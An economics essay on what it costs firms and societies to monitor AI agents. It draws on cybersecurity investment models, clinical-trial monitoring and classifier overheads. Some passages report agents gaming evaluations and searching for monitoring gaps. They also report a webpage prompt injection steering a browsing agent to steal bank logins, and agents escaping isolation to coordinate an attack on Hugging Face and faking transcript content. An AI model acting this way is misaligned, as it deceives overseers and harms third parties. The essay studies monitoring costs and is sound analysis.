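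The ceiling can also fail if the threat responds to the defense. Gordon and Loeb hold the probability of an attack constant. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker to the model, and the defender may then do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss. Accidents by AI agents fit Gordon and Loeb's model reasonably well. An agent that looked for gaps in its monitoring would be more like the attacker, and would justify more spending.

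Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of public assets from their model, because a firm facing ruin would not value a gamble at its average outcome. The 37% figure is therefore a guide to what firms will pay to protect against ordinary losses, and it sets no limit on what a society should pay to avoid a disaster.

### Market prices as a restraint on AI agents

Gordon and Loeb consider a single firm, while Pinter studies agents throughout an economy diverting computing capacity at the same time. Each agent's objective is the sum of the firm's expected profit and a score from an unauthorized task, such as passing an evaluation without doing the intended work. The agent moves capacity to that task until another unit would reduce expected profit by as much as it adds to the score.

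Price changes limit how much the agents divert even if nobody monitors them. As they divert more, firms have less useful AI and want fewer workers at the old wage, so wages fall. With useful AI scarcer and the labor it works with cheaper, the next unit of useful AI earns more. With the values in Pinter's main illustration, halving the amount of useful AI cuts output by 13% and raises the profit on the last unit by 74%, compared with 59% if wages didn't fall. If the unauthorized task carries little enough weight in the agents' objective, they may divert nothing.

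Prices restrain the agent only if its objective includes the firm's profit, which is a strong assumption.

It also weakens when diversion puts everyone at risk. In the model, more diversion across the economy makes a common loss more likely. Such a loss destroys part of every firm's output but doesn't affect the agents' scores, so as the risk rises, useful work becomes less rewarding relative to the unauthorized task. The agents then divert more, which raises the risk again. When Pinter makes the common loss nearly total, the same economy has three possible equilibria, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. Expectations help determine which one occurs.

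An extension adds paid verification, which lets an owner spend money to reduce the weight of the unauthorized task in the agent's objective, for instance with hidden tests that deny credit for code that only appears to work. The first small amount of verification costs almost nothing and brings some return, so owners whose agents divert capacity always buy some. This matches the result for human supervision.

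Owners can buy too much verification as well as too little. They don't account for the rise in wages when all firms verify more, so without common risk they would buy too much, and a small coordinated cut would leave people better off. With common risk, verification by one firm also protects the others, which pushes owners toward buying too little, and either effect can be larger.

Pinter gets a clearer answer for a coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification. People gain from it, even where adding verification to the existing capacity would not have helped them. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output hardly changes at first, while diversion falls. The lower common risk then makes useful work more rewarding, so agents do more of it. The result covers small shifts from the private optimum and requires that the feedback from common risk is not too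 strong.

In Pinter's numerical example of this shift, owners initially spend a little over a third as much on verification as on AI capacity, and the agents still divert 37% of the capacity. Pinter chose those values for illustration, so they are not a forecast of the overhead ratio.

In a separate exercise, Pinter asked four language models to estimate three of the model's parameters for a hypothetical population of 10,000 software firms: how strongly the agents favor the unauthorized task, how likely a common loss is, and how much income would survive it. The central answers in their twelve assessments imply that agents divert 1% to 6.6% of capacity and that the probability of a common loss over a year is 0.1% to 1.3%. These are guesses by language models, and the low diversion is largely an input, as Pinter acknowledges. The language models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which imply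 loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%. The exercise took firms' controls as fixed, so it does not estimate how much verification they would buy.

### Harm that falls on others

Firms pay for monitoring in all these cases because they bear the losses it prevents. They have no such reason to prevent harm to other people. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, add outsiders' losses to the earlier model. The amount of spending that is best for society then exceeds the amount that is best for the firm by at most 37% of the outsiders' expected loss.

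The firm in the first row of the table faces an expected loss of $1 million and can halve the risk for $100,000. If outsiders stand to lose another $5 million, the firm still spends $279,000, but the best amount for society is $538,000. Spending the extra $259,000 would prevent $721,000 of expected harm. The firm would recover $120,000 of it through lower losses of its own, so its net cost would be about $138,000. That is small next to the harm prevented, but a firm with no profit to spare can't bear it if its rivals don't. The US Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), called this kind of shortfall "rational underinvestment".

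Customers can take their business elsewhere, but they have trouble judging a firm's security, just as they have trouble judging how well AI work has been checked. In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a model published by the Bank of Canada, firms spend too little on security even though they can try to signal their spending to clients. A regulator can correct this with a required minimum or a law that shifts the cost of attacks from clients to firms.

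For AI, such a law would raise the amount of monitoring that is most profitable for a firm, without anyone having to specify how firms should monitor. It would work less well for the largest harms. A firm with $50 million in assets whose agents could do $1 billion of damage can lose only the $50 million, so it will monitor as if that were the most damage they could do. A required minimum avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide how much monitoring is enough and check that firms are doing it.

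## The view that monitoring can be made cheap enough not to matter

On a third view, how cheaply firms can monitor matters more than how much they are willing to pay. If a firm spends 60% of its costs on AI and good design keeps *m* at 2%, its cost gap is 1.2%, which even modest rents would cover. Such designs use software for most checks, sample routine work, and reserve expensive checks for actions that could do serious damage. Low monitoring costs would also make a required minimum easier to impose, and some firms would meet it voluntarily.

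### Concentrating the cost on dangerous actions

Ozzie Gooen argues in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* that if a lab pays the safety tax only on the few actions that could end in catastrophe, the average tax can be low even if the rate on those actions is enormous. In Gooen's example, a 100-fold cost on 0.1% of actions adds roughly 10% to the total. The warning that a lab with a large safety tax will be undercut assumes that the lab pays the tax on everything its AI does.

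Gooen's tax covers safer models as well as closer monitoring, but the arithmetic is the same for both. If dangerous actions make up a share *f* of AI spending, and handling them safely multiplies their cost by *k*, then

*m* = *f* × (*k* − 1)

| Dangerous share of AI spending | *m* at 10-fold cost | *m* at 100-fold cost | Cost gap at 100-fold cost, if AI is 60% of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.99% | 0.6% |
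| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.9% | 5.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 99% | 59% |

Gooen discusses reserving the expensive treatment for less than 1% of tasks, and thinks it might be acceptable for those tasks to cost 100 times as much. If a full 1% of tasks cost that much, the AI bill would nearly double. The case for cheap monitoring therefore depends on how narrowly a firm can identify its dangerous actions.

*f* is a share of spending, not of the number of actions. Migrating a company's main database probably takes an agent much longer than summarizing a meeting. If dangerous actions are 0.1% of all actions but each costs ten times the average, they account for 1% of spending, and *m* is 99% again.

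One way Gooen suggests to keep the share small is to get better at telling which tasks are critical, starting with obvious cases such as the development of frontier AI. Customers might do some of this sorting themselves. Gooen expects that they would pay 100 times as much for a more robust agent for some of their most important work. That seems right where a failure would hurt the customer, but few customers would pay that much to protect strangers. A rule could cover those cases, and Gooen mentions that only vetted, perhaps government-approved, agents might be allowed to carry out certain sensitive decisions in AI development.

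The other way is to confine dangerous steps to a few places. Companies already let only a few employees make payments and require everyone else to send them requests. Similarly, a firm could deny most of its agents access to payments and live databases, and pass their requests to one closely watched agent. This looks more promising to me than sorting tasks, because the firm decides where damage can occur instead of having to recognize the danger in each task.

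The weakness of limiting agents' access is that the limits only cover failures somebody foresaw, as Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) point out in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*. They also report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for taking action, such as editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. Firms are therefore granting more of the access that this approach would restrict.

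A harmless task can also turn dangerous halfway through. Srikumar and Nguyen describe how an instruction hidden in a webpage sent Perplexity's browsing agent, Comet, to a user's banking site to extract the login details. Most firms would class reading a webpage as low-risk, so they need to check even routine actions, at least briefly. Gooen accepts that risk might be spread widely rather than concentrated, but doesn't expect it to be.

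### A cheap screen and an expensive check

A firm that can't tell in advance which actions are dangerous can run a cheap screen on all of them and an expensive check on only the flagged ones, as OpenAI does. Srikumar and Nguyen credit this design with cutting the computing overhead of one set of Anthropic's filters from 23% to about 1%. The savings depend mainly on how often the screen flags harmless actions.

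Suppose a firm's agents take a million actions at one cent each, or $10,000 in total, and 1,000 of those actions are dangerous. The screen costs $100 in total and flags 900 of the dangerous actions. An AI investigator then examines every flagged action for 10 cents each. Without the screen, investigating every action would cost $100,000, so *m* would be 1,000%.

| Share of harmless actions flagged | Total flagged | Cost of screen and investigator | *m* |
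|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,800 | $10,180 | 102% |
| 1% | 10,890 | $1,189 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1,899 | $290 | 2.9% |

Harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so with a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 92% of flagged actions are harmless. Safer agents would therefore hardly reduce the bill. If only 100 of the million actions were dangerous, monitoring would still cost $1,109.

Human review quickly adds to the cost. If the investigator passes one case in a hundred to a person, who spends five minutes on it at $60 an hour, the 109 reviews cost about $545 and *m* rises from 12% to 17%. Human review would then cover about one action in 9,000 but make up nearly a third of the monitoring cost. Srikumar and Nguyen warn that cybersecurity analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the real ones.

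As with auto mode, a screen that raises fewer false alarms tends to miss more dangerous actions. The investigator receives only the actions the screen flags, so in the example 100 dangerous actions get through however good the investigator is.

Sampling is another way to save. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of network security, where firms may log only one packet of data in 1,000. If the firm above sent the investigator one in every 1,000 of its actions, chosen at random, it would pay $100, or 1% of its AI spending. This works well for faults that recur. If an agent mishandles 1% of its actions, a sample of 1,000 should contain about ten examples. But if the agent does one disastrous thing in a million actions, the sample has a 0.1% chance of including it, and the investigator may review it only after the damage is done.

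### Risk-based monitoring in clinical trials

Drug trials have already moved from checking all their data to checking selectively, and researchers have measured some of the results. In a typical large trial, staff at many hospitals copy information from medical records into the trial's database. The sponsor, usually a drug company or university, sends monitors to compare the entries with the records. This is called source data verification, and many sponsors used to verify every entry.

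Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, cite estimates that verification accounts for 25% to 40% of the cost of a trial, which adds 33% to 67% to the trial's other costs. The US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency both began promoting risk-based monitoring in 2013, according to *Monitoring in practice*, a survey of academic trials in the UK. Under this approach, sponsors concentrate on the data and procedures that matter most for patients' safety and the trial's conclusions.

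The best evidence on how reduced monitoring affects quality comes from *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017), which randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to extensive or reduced monitoring. Monitors at the extensive sites verified all the data for every patient. Those at the reduced sites still confirmed that every patient they covered existed and had consented, but they verified other key data for as few as 20% of patients. In the medium-risk trials, they raised this to at least 50% at sites with noticeable problems. Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as much time on site.

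Independent auditors, who did not know which sites had received which level of monitoring, then looked for major violations of the rules. They found at least one violation for 64% of patients under extensive monitoring and 59% under reduced monitoring. After allowing for differences between trials and sites, Brosteanu and colleagues found no sign that extensive monitoring had helped, and they could rule out a benefit of more than about 8 percentage points.

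This is good evidence that sponsors can drop a lot of checking with little loss of quality, but the loss is small partly because full checking was achieving so little. Neither kind of monitoring seemed to prevent violations, and sites did not improve with later patients. Brosteanu and colleagues largely blamed needlessly complicated trial rules, which more checking would not fix. They also left out high-risk trials, where their method would have called for nearly full monitoring.

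Sites under reduced monitoring never reported 31% of the serious medical events they had failed to report on time, compared with 18% for sites under extensive monitoring. The experiment was not designed to test for this, but the difference should worry anyone who wants to apply the results to AI, because these reports are the closest thing in the data to a warning of rare, severe harm.

Concentrating checks also requires knowing where the problems are. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) tested this in three cancer trials, whose staff chose sites to visit using warning signs such as missing forms or an unusual number of serious medical events. Monitors visited 42 of these sites and, for each, a similar site that had shown few or no warning signs. They found new serious problems at 88% of the suspect sites and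 81% of the others.

Most of the problems concerned consent forms, especially delays in asking patients to consent again after minor changes. When those repeat consents were left out, 86% of the suspect sites and 60% of the others had serious problems, so the warning signs were somewhat informative. Even so, a sponsor that visited only the suspect sites would have missed serious problems at more than half of the others. If an AI firm's screen sorted actions this badly, the firm would save money mainly by missing problems.

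Recording data well from the start may be a better way to save money. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a COVID-19 trial with 1,111 patients that did no source data verification during enrollment. Staff filled in a short daily checklist for each patient, some hospitals transferred laboratory results automatically, and a central team of doctors reviewed deaths and other serious events every week.

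One of the trial's funders later insisted on verification, so monitors rechecked 23% of the forms. They corrected 0.36% of the data fields, and the trial's conclusions stayed the same. The work took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, or about $4,900 for each field changed. The people who ran the trial also did this analysis, but the cost was so high for so few corrections that a neutral team would probably have reached a similar view.

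Regulators now accept much lighter checking of clinical trials. The FDA's *A Risk-Based Approach to Monitoring of Clinical Investigations* (2023) advises sponsors to focus on critical data, which may spare them extensive verification and frequent routine visits to every site. It also tells them to watch for unlikely risks that could have serious consequences. The current guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug trials, allows sponsors to rely on central analysis of the data alone. The FDA issued its final version of that guideline in September 2025 (Galio 2026, *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*).

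Sponsors were slow to use this freedom. Before the pandemic, industry adoption was only 20% for reduced verification and 16% for central monitoring, according to Hamidi and colleagues. The researchers found no study that measured in absolute terms how accurate verification is, and they suggest that this uncertainty held sponsors back. AI firms may reduce monitoring sooner, because a drug company that drops a check risks having a regulator reject its trial, while most users of AI agents face no comparable risk.

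### Shared blind spots and rare harms

Hamidi and colleagues also doubt that full verification was ever as reliable as its reputation suggests. A monitor comparing a database with a medical record does much the same mental work as the person who copied the data, and probably makes mistakes about as often. AI monitoring has a similar problem. It typically means having one frontier AI agent review the actions and reasoning of another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). If the two agents learned from similar data, they may share misconceptions, which is also why Catalini and colleagues distrust AI checkers.

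Suppose a checker catches 90% of the mistakes it can recognize, but shares the misconceptions behind half of the agent's mistakes. It then catches 45% of all mistakes. A second checker with the same misconceptions raises that to 49.5% at most, whereas two checkers with no blind spots and unrelated lapses would catch 99%. Running many cheap AI checks therefore catches far fewer mistakes than their individual scores suggest.

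A check that uses a different source avoids this, and it can be cheap. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* compares two ways to confirm survival data for 533 patients at 75 sites. Sending monitors to read the medical records would have cost about £21,400, while matching patients against national death records cost about £2,000. Similarly, ordinary software can compare an agent's account of its payments with the bank's records. But no outside record shows whether code has a subtle security flaw, so such checks cover only part of what agents do.

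When harms are rare, a firm may not find out that its rule for choosing what to check is wrong. Suppose it classes some work as low-risk and checks one action in 1,000, but one in 100,000 is dangerous. On average, the agents will take 100 million actions, about 1,000 of them dangerous, before the firm checks a dangerous one. It will probably notice sooner if the dangerous actions cost it money, but it may not if they harm other people.

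Random checks that find no dangerous actions don't prove that such actions are very rare. After 1,000 clean checks, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a firm would need about 3 million clean checks, which would cost $300,000 at 10 cents each.

Firms can learn faster by testing their monitors on known cases. AISI uses a monitor to look for cheating in its tests of AI models, and it estimated how many cases the monitor missed by using examples that people had found by hand. It still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Known examples also can't show how well a monitor catches kinds of misbehavior that nobody has thought of.

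Any such estimate can also go out of date when a developer releases a new model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. A firm that holds *m* at 3% of its AI budget could therefore get less protection each year.

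## What monitoring AI costs today

Few developers publish what they spend on monitoring, but Anthropic has reported how much compute two versions of one system add. The system uses misuse classifiers, which are AI models that read conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run Claude, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the newer version adds about 1%.

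### How the classifiers became cheaper

The cost of Anthropic's monitoring rose before it fell. The first version used one classifier for the user's question and a smaller one for Claude's answer. Anthropic then replaced both with a single classifier that reads the question and answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this worked better but cost about 50% more. Next, Anthropic added a small classifier that screens traffic first and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. Finally, it replaced the small classifier with a probe, which costs almost nothing because it reuses numbers that Claude has already computed.

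Multiplying these changes through gives a rough overhead ratio for each version:

| Version | Change in cost | Implied *m* |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | | 23.7% |
| One classifier that reads both | 50% more | 36% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5.4 times less | 6.6% |
| Probe, then a probe and a classifier together | 8 times less | 0.8% |

The last figure is close to Anthropic's own 1%. Tiered checking accounts for only part of the fall. Of the 5.4-fold reduction in the third row, a factor of 3 came from updating the larger classifier and running it more efficiently, and the remaining factor of 1.8 came from the tiers.

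This was an efficiency gain as defined here. Testers found serious weaknesses in the final system about a quarter as often as in the first, though the tests changed somewhat between versions. The refusal rate for harmless requests also fell, from 0.38% to 0.05%.

The 1% figure is still a poor guide to what other firms would pay, because it applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model. If the same classifier monitored a model that cost a fifth as much to run, *m* would be closer to 5%. A firm that rents a model over the internet usually can't see the model's internal numbers, so it can't use a probe. For such a firm, the 6.6% in the third row is a more realistic starting point.

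The classifiers also look for only one kind of misuse by customers. OpenAI's overhead of roughly 20% is for monitoring its own agents, which takes more context and more reasoning. A developer might well have to pay for both kinds of monitoring.

### Human review

Human review can cost far more than the AI when the AI is cheap. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 16 programmers working on software they knew well. With AI tools, the programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. They earned $150 an hour, so this cost about $13.50 per hour of work. A typical subscription to a coding tool cost $20 a month at the time, or about 12 cents per working hour, which puts the overhead ratio *m* above 10,000%.

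No firm would have noticed a ratio of that size in its budget, because AI was less than 0.1% of the cost of the work. The cost gap was about 9% of the programmer's pay, which is still substantial. But programmers had always spent time checking code, and some of the 9% replaced checks they would have made on their own work.

The same review time is a much smaller share of AI spending once firms use agents heavily. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The top tenth used more than $7,000. Average use was therefore at least $940 a day, since a tenth of the researchers used at least $7,000 and another four-tenths used at least $600. Reviewing for 9% of an eight-hour day at $150 an hour would cost $108, so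 *m* would be at most 11%.

But that person would have 43 minutes to check about 25 hours of agent activity, because OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human effort. Spending even one minute on every ten minutes of activity would take two and a half hours a day and cost about $370, which raises *m* to as much as 40%. Running time is an imperfect measure of how much there is to check, since an agent may spend an hour waiting for a test to finish. Still, the ratio was below one before June, and no research staff could have increased its reading that quickly.

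Firms can avoid most of this cost by having people review only alerts. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of runs and raised roughly 1,000 moderate alerts. If each alert took two hours to review at $100 an hour, and there were 20 million runs, human review would cost one cent per run. The low number of alerts could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed problems, but the review cost per run is the same in both cases.

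### Logs

Srikumar and Nguyen consider a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. They argue that if the bank logged every model call, reasoning step and tool use, the logs would be impractically expensive to store and process. They don't give a figure, and the claim seems too strong for storage alone.

A million tokens of text takes up about four megabytes. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing it for the six months that the EU's AI Act requires would cost about a twentieth of a cent. If the bank paid $5 for the AI to process those tokens, storage would add 0.01%. A logging service that charged a hundred times as much would still add only 1%. Images and repeated copies of the same text would increase the bill, but only a large number of them would make storage a major cost.

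Srikumar and Nguyen are more convincing about the other difficulties. Several companies hold the records and don't share them, and somebody has to search the records for signs of trouble.

### Investigating an incident

OpenAI found out in 2026 how much such a search can cost. In July, it was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

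METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they used about $400,000 of API credits, which buy access to AI models, and OpenAI provided the credits for free. METR took no payment for the work.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, so the credits work out to roughly $300 per transcript, although some were spent analyzing the agents' 70,000 messages and files. If each of the three investigators' time was worth $1,500 a day, their six days cost $27,000, a fifteenth as much as the credits. Any time they spent working away from OpenAI's offices would add to that labor cost. Even at this price, METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

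The $400,000 of credits cost OpenAI less than their face value. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, cites a report that OpenAI earned a 70% margin on compute. If that margin is the share of the price left after paying for the compute, the credits cost OpenAI about $120,000.

OpenAI's own investigation was much larger. By early August it had used 3 million hours of processor time to scan more than 7 billion logs. Three infrastructure experts told Forlini that this processor time was worth between $4 million and $15 million, and Forlini considers $7 million a safe guess. At $7 million, the scan cost about a tenth of a cent per log, or about $300,000 a day if it began on July 13, after the attack had wound down. OpenAI may not have spent any extra money, since it could have taken the computing time from research, but that would have delayed the research.

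The search later widened to other activity by OpenAI's models, and the company alerted more than 100 organizations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). By October the review covered 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records and cost more than $500,000 a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) cites the Guardian for the daily cost, and Kitson's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (2026) gives the same figure. Storing all those records at 2 cents per gigabyte per month would cost $1 million a month, compared with $15 million for reviewing them.

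None of these reports gives the spending on AI work needed to calculate an overhead ratio. For a developer that spent $10 billion a year on compute, a review costing $500,000 a day would equal 1.8% of compute spending while it lasted. A two-month review would cost $30 million, or 0.3% of the year's compute spending. So a large developer could pay for an investigation like this every year without much effect on *m*.

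A smaller firm could not count on that. If it spent $2 million a year on AI, an inquiry that used $400,000 of AI credits would add 20% to that year's AI bill. Most firms will have simpler incidents to investigate, but some of the work, such as collecting records and working out what happened, doesn't shrink in proportion to the firm.

Investigations and routine monitoring are also partly substitutes. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI's agents entered a New South Wales government website in June, but OpenAI didn't discover this until September 29. Checking the logs in June would have used some of the same computing power and warned the state government three months earlier. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that constantly monitoring agents' logs seemed like a basic precaution.

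Srikumar and Nguyen go further, writing that monitoring built after a breach always costs more than monitoring built in advance. An analyst quoted by Slater-Robins (2026), in *The hidden cost of AI is now governance*, similarly says that the biggest cost in many companies has been adding controls to AI systems already in place. That is plausible, but starting early doesn't save every firm money. If controls cost $1 million now and $3 million after an incident, waiting is cheaper for the firm unless the chance of an incident exceeds one in three. Harm to the firm from the incident itself would lower that threshold.

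An incident can also raise the routine cost of monitoring long after the investigation ends. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI says it is putting significantly more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning, but doesn't say how much.

### What the EU's AI Act was expected to cost

The best-known official estimates of compliance costs come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect. The Commission took an average high-risk system to cost €170,000 and estimated three kinds of expense:

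| Expense | Estimate | Share of the system's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000–7,000 | 3.5–4.1% |
| Verifying compliance | €3,000–7,500 | 1.8–4.4% |
| Human oversight by the firm using the system | €5,000–8,000 a year | 2.9–4.7% a year |

Of the three, only human oversight is clearly monitoring in the sense used here, and only it recurs every year. Over five years it would cost €25,000 to €40,000, or 15% to 24% of the system's price. It would be a smaller share of the firm's total AI spending, which also includes running and maintaining the system.

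People often quote a much higher figure of 17%, from a study for the Commission led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. The study estimated that a firm that had done none of the required work before would spend about €29,000 to meet all the requirements for a high-risk system costing €170,000. This includes work on training data, documentation and accuracy as well as human oversight, so the 17% is not an overhead ratio for monitoring. It is also an upper bound, because many firms already test and document their systems for their own reasons.

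The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the law, applied the 17% to all AI spending and concluded that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. The CEPS researchers objected that the figure applied only to high-risk systems, and only to firms starting from nothing. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. If those systems account for the same share of spending, even the full 17% comes to only 0.9% to 2.6% of all AI spending.

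That average understates the cost for a firm that sells only high-risk systems. All of these estimates also predate AI agents. A few thousand euros a year might pay for someone to review the decisions of a system that ranks job applications, but not for someone to monitor agents that work around the clock.

### Verifying limits on computing

If countries agreed to limit the computing power developers use to train AI, they would have to check one another's compliance. Researchers have worked out how countries might do this in more detail than they have worked out what it would cost.

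*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the saved copies came from a permitted training run. The inspectors could repeat parts of the training to confirm this. Repeating 1% of the training would add at least 1% to the developer's compute.

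Random sampling keeps the number of inspections low. If a share *f* of a country's chips were used in a forbidden run, and examining any one of them would reveal it, inspectors would need to examine about 3/*f* chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one. That means 300 chips if the share is 1% and 3,000 if it is 0.1%, whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. At an assumed $1,000 per inspection, the larger sample would cost $3 million, compared with $300 billion for ten million chips at $30,000 each.

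A data center with $3 billion of chips that last four years uses up about $2 million of their value every day, so shutting it down for a day for an inspection would cost far more than examining 300 chips. Inspectors would probably have to work while the chips were running, and without learning the developer's secrets.

Sampling also works only for chips that the inspectors know about. A government that wanted to cheat would hide some of its chips, and finding them requires sales records, customs checks and intelligence work. This could easily be the largest cost, and it is much harder to estimate because it depends on how hard the government tries to hide the chips.

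### Why cheaper AI may not make monitoring a smaller share

Cheaper AI lowers the cost of both agents and automated monitors, which by itself leaves *m* unchanged. But *m* can still rise as firms use more AI, because people have to review more alerts. Suppose a firm spends $100 on agents, $10 on automated monitors and $5 on human review, so *m* is 15%. If the price of AI falls by 80% and the firm runs five times as many agents, it still spends $100 on agents and $10 on automated monitors. But it gets five times as many alerts, so human review costs $25 and *m* rises to 35%. To keep *m* at 15%, the firm would have to cut the number of alerts per agent by 80%, ideally by reducing false alarms rather than ignoring more real ones.

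A cheaper agent doesn't necessarily allow a cheaper monitor. How much checking an action needs depends on the damage it could do, and a payment sent to the wrong account costs the firm the same whichever agent sent it. If a firm switches to a small model for such work but keeps a large one to check it, *m* rises even though the firm's total bill falls.

Running more agents can also create new things to monitor. In the Hugging Face incident, much of the important activity was interaction between agents, and 1,200 agents make about 719,000 possible pairs. A monitor doesn't have to examine every pair, but one that reads each transcript in isolation could easily miss a joint plan. METR also found that agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so a firm may need a separate record of its agents' actions to check the transcripts against.

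Google DeepMind expects the same trend. In its 2026 plan for monitoring its internal agents, quoted by Srikumar and Nguyen, the company writes that containing and overseeing them will take "increasingly costly measures". That refers to total cost, which could rise while *m* fell if spending on agents grew faster. For *m* to fall, developers would have to keep finding savings like those in Anthropic's classifiers, where a later version had a lower overhead than the early one it replaced.

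## How much labor nations spend on guarding and supervision

AI monitoring is too new for anyone to know what an economy will pay for it over decades, but employers and governments have paid people to check on other people for much longer. Bowles and Jayadev estimate that guard labor made up about a quarter of the US labor force in 2002, four times its share in 1890. Rich economies can evidently support a lot of guard labor, but that quarter includes people who check nobody's work, and the fourfold rise depends heavily on how one counts supervisors before the Second World War.

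### Who counts as guard labor

Bowles and Jayadev's measure of guard labor covers supervisors, police, private guards, court and prison staff, soldiers, the Defense Department's civilian employees and the workers who make military equipment. These people enforce claims or protect property instead of producing goods, though Bowles and Jayadev don't mean the work is unnecessary.

The count also includes the unemployed and prisoners, for a reason that comes from theory. In the model behind the count, a government sets the tax on profits and the level of employment so that owners' wealth grows as fast as possible:

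growth of wealth = (1 − tax rate) × profit rate − share of wealth lost to theft or confiscation

The tax pays for police, prisons and the army, which reduce the losses. The government should raise it until another dollar of tax prevents only a dollar of losses, which is Gordon and Loeb's rule for a firm's security spending applied to a whole country. Workers fear dismissal less when jobs are plentiful, so effort costs employers more, but theft rises when jobs are scarce. The best policy for owners therefore leaves some people out of work and some in prison. Neither group guards anything, but Bowles and Jayadev count both as guard labor because the threats of dismissal and prison depend on them.

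Neither group has a counterpart in AI monitoring, because an AI agent doesn't work harder when other agents are idle. Excluding both groups, guard labor in the United States comes to about one worker in five.

### The rise in the United States

Bowles and Jayadev measured guard labor near peaks of the business cycle, so that recessions would not distort the trend. All figures are percentages of the labor force:

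| Year | Supervisors | Unemployed | Guards, police, military and prisoners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 1929 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| 1948 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 18.9 |
| 1966 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 20.9 |
| 1979 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 23.4 |
| 1989 | 13.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 24.9 |
| 2002 | 15.7 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 26.1 |

More than two-fifths of the whole rise comes from a single jump in supervisors between 1929 and 1948. A change from one supervisor per 70 workers to one per ten in 19 years is hard to believe for American firms, and Bowles and Jayadev used different sources before and after the war. *Measuring the Transaction Sector in the American Economy, 1870-1970* (Wallis and North, 1986) gives census figures that show a much smaller change, with managers and foremen rising from about 8% of workers in 1930 to 10% in 1950.

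Wallis and North include business owners, some of whom had no staff to supervise, so 8% is probably too high for 1929. But if 8% were right, total guard labor that year would have been about 14% of the labor force and would have nearly doubled by 2002 instead of nearly quadrupling.

The postwar rise is better established. In *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, Petach and Wilson (2024) estimate that guard labor grew from 19.5% of the labor force in 1950 to 29.4% in 2017. Their 1950 figure is close to the earlier estimate for 1948.

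After the war, the military's share of the labor force peaked at 5.4% in 1966 and fell to 1.5% by 2002. But guards and police increased, and the share of them working for private employers rose from 28% in 1890 to 47% in 2002.

### How many people supervise

Supervisors are the largest group in the count and the hardest to identify. To count them for 1979, Bowles and Jayadev used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which describes more than a thousand jobs. They included people who work mainly with other people, rather than with things or data, and who supervise those people. This group made up 11.7% of the labor force.

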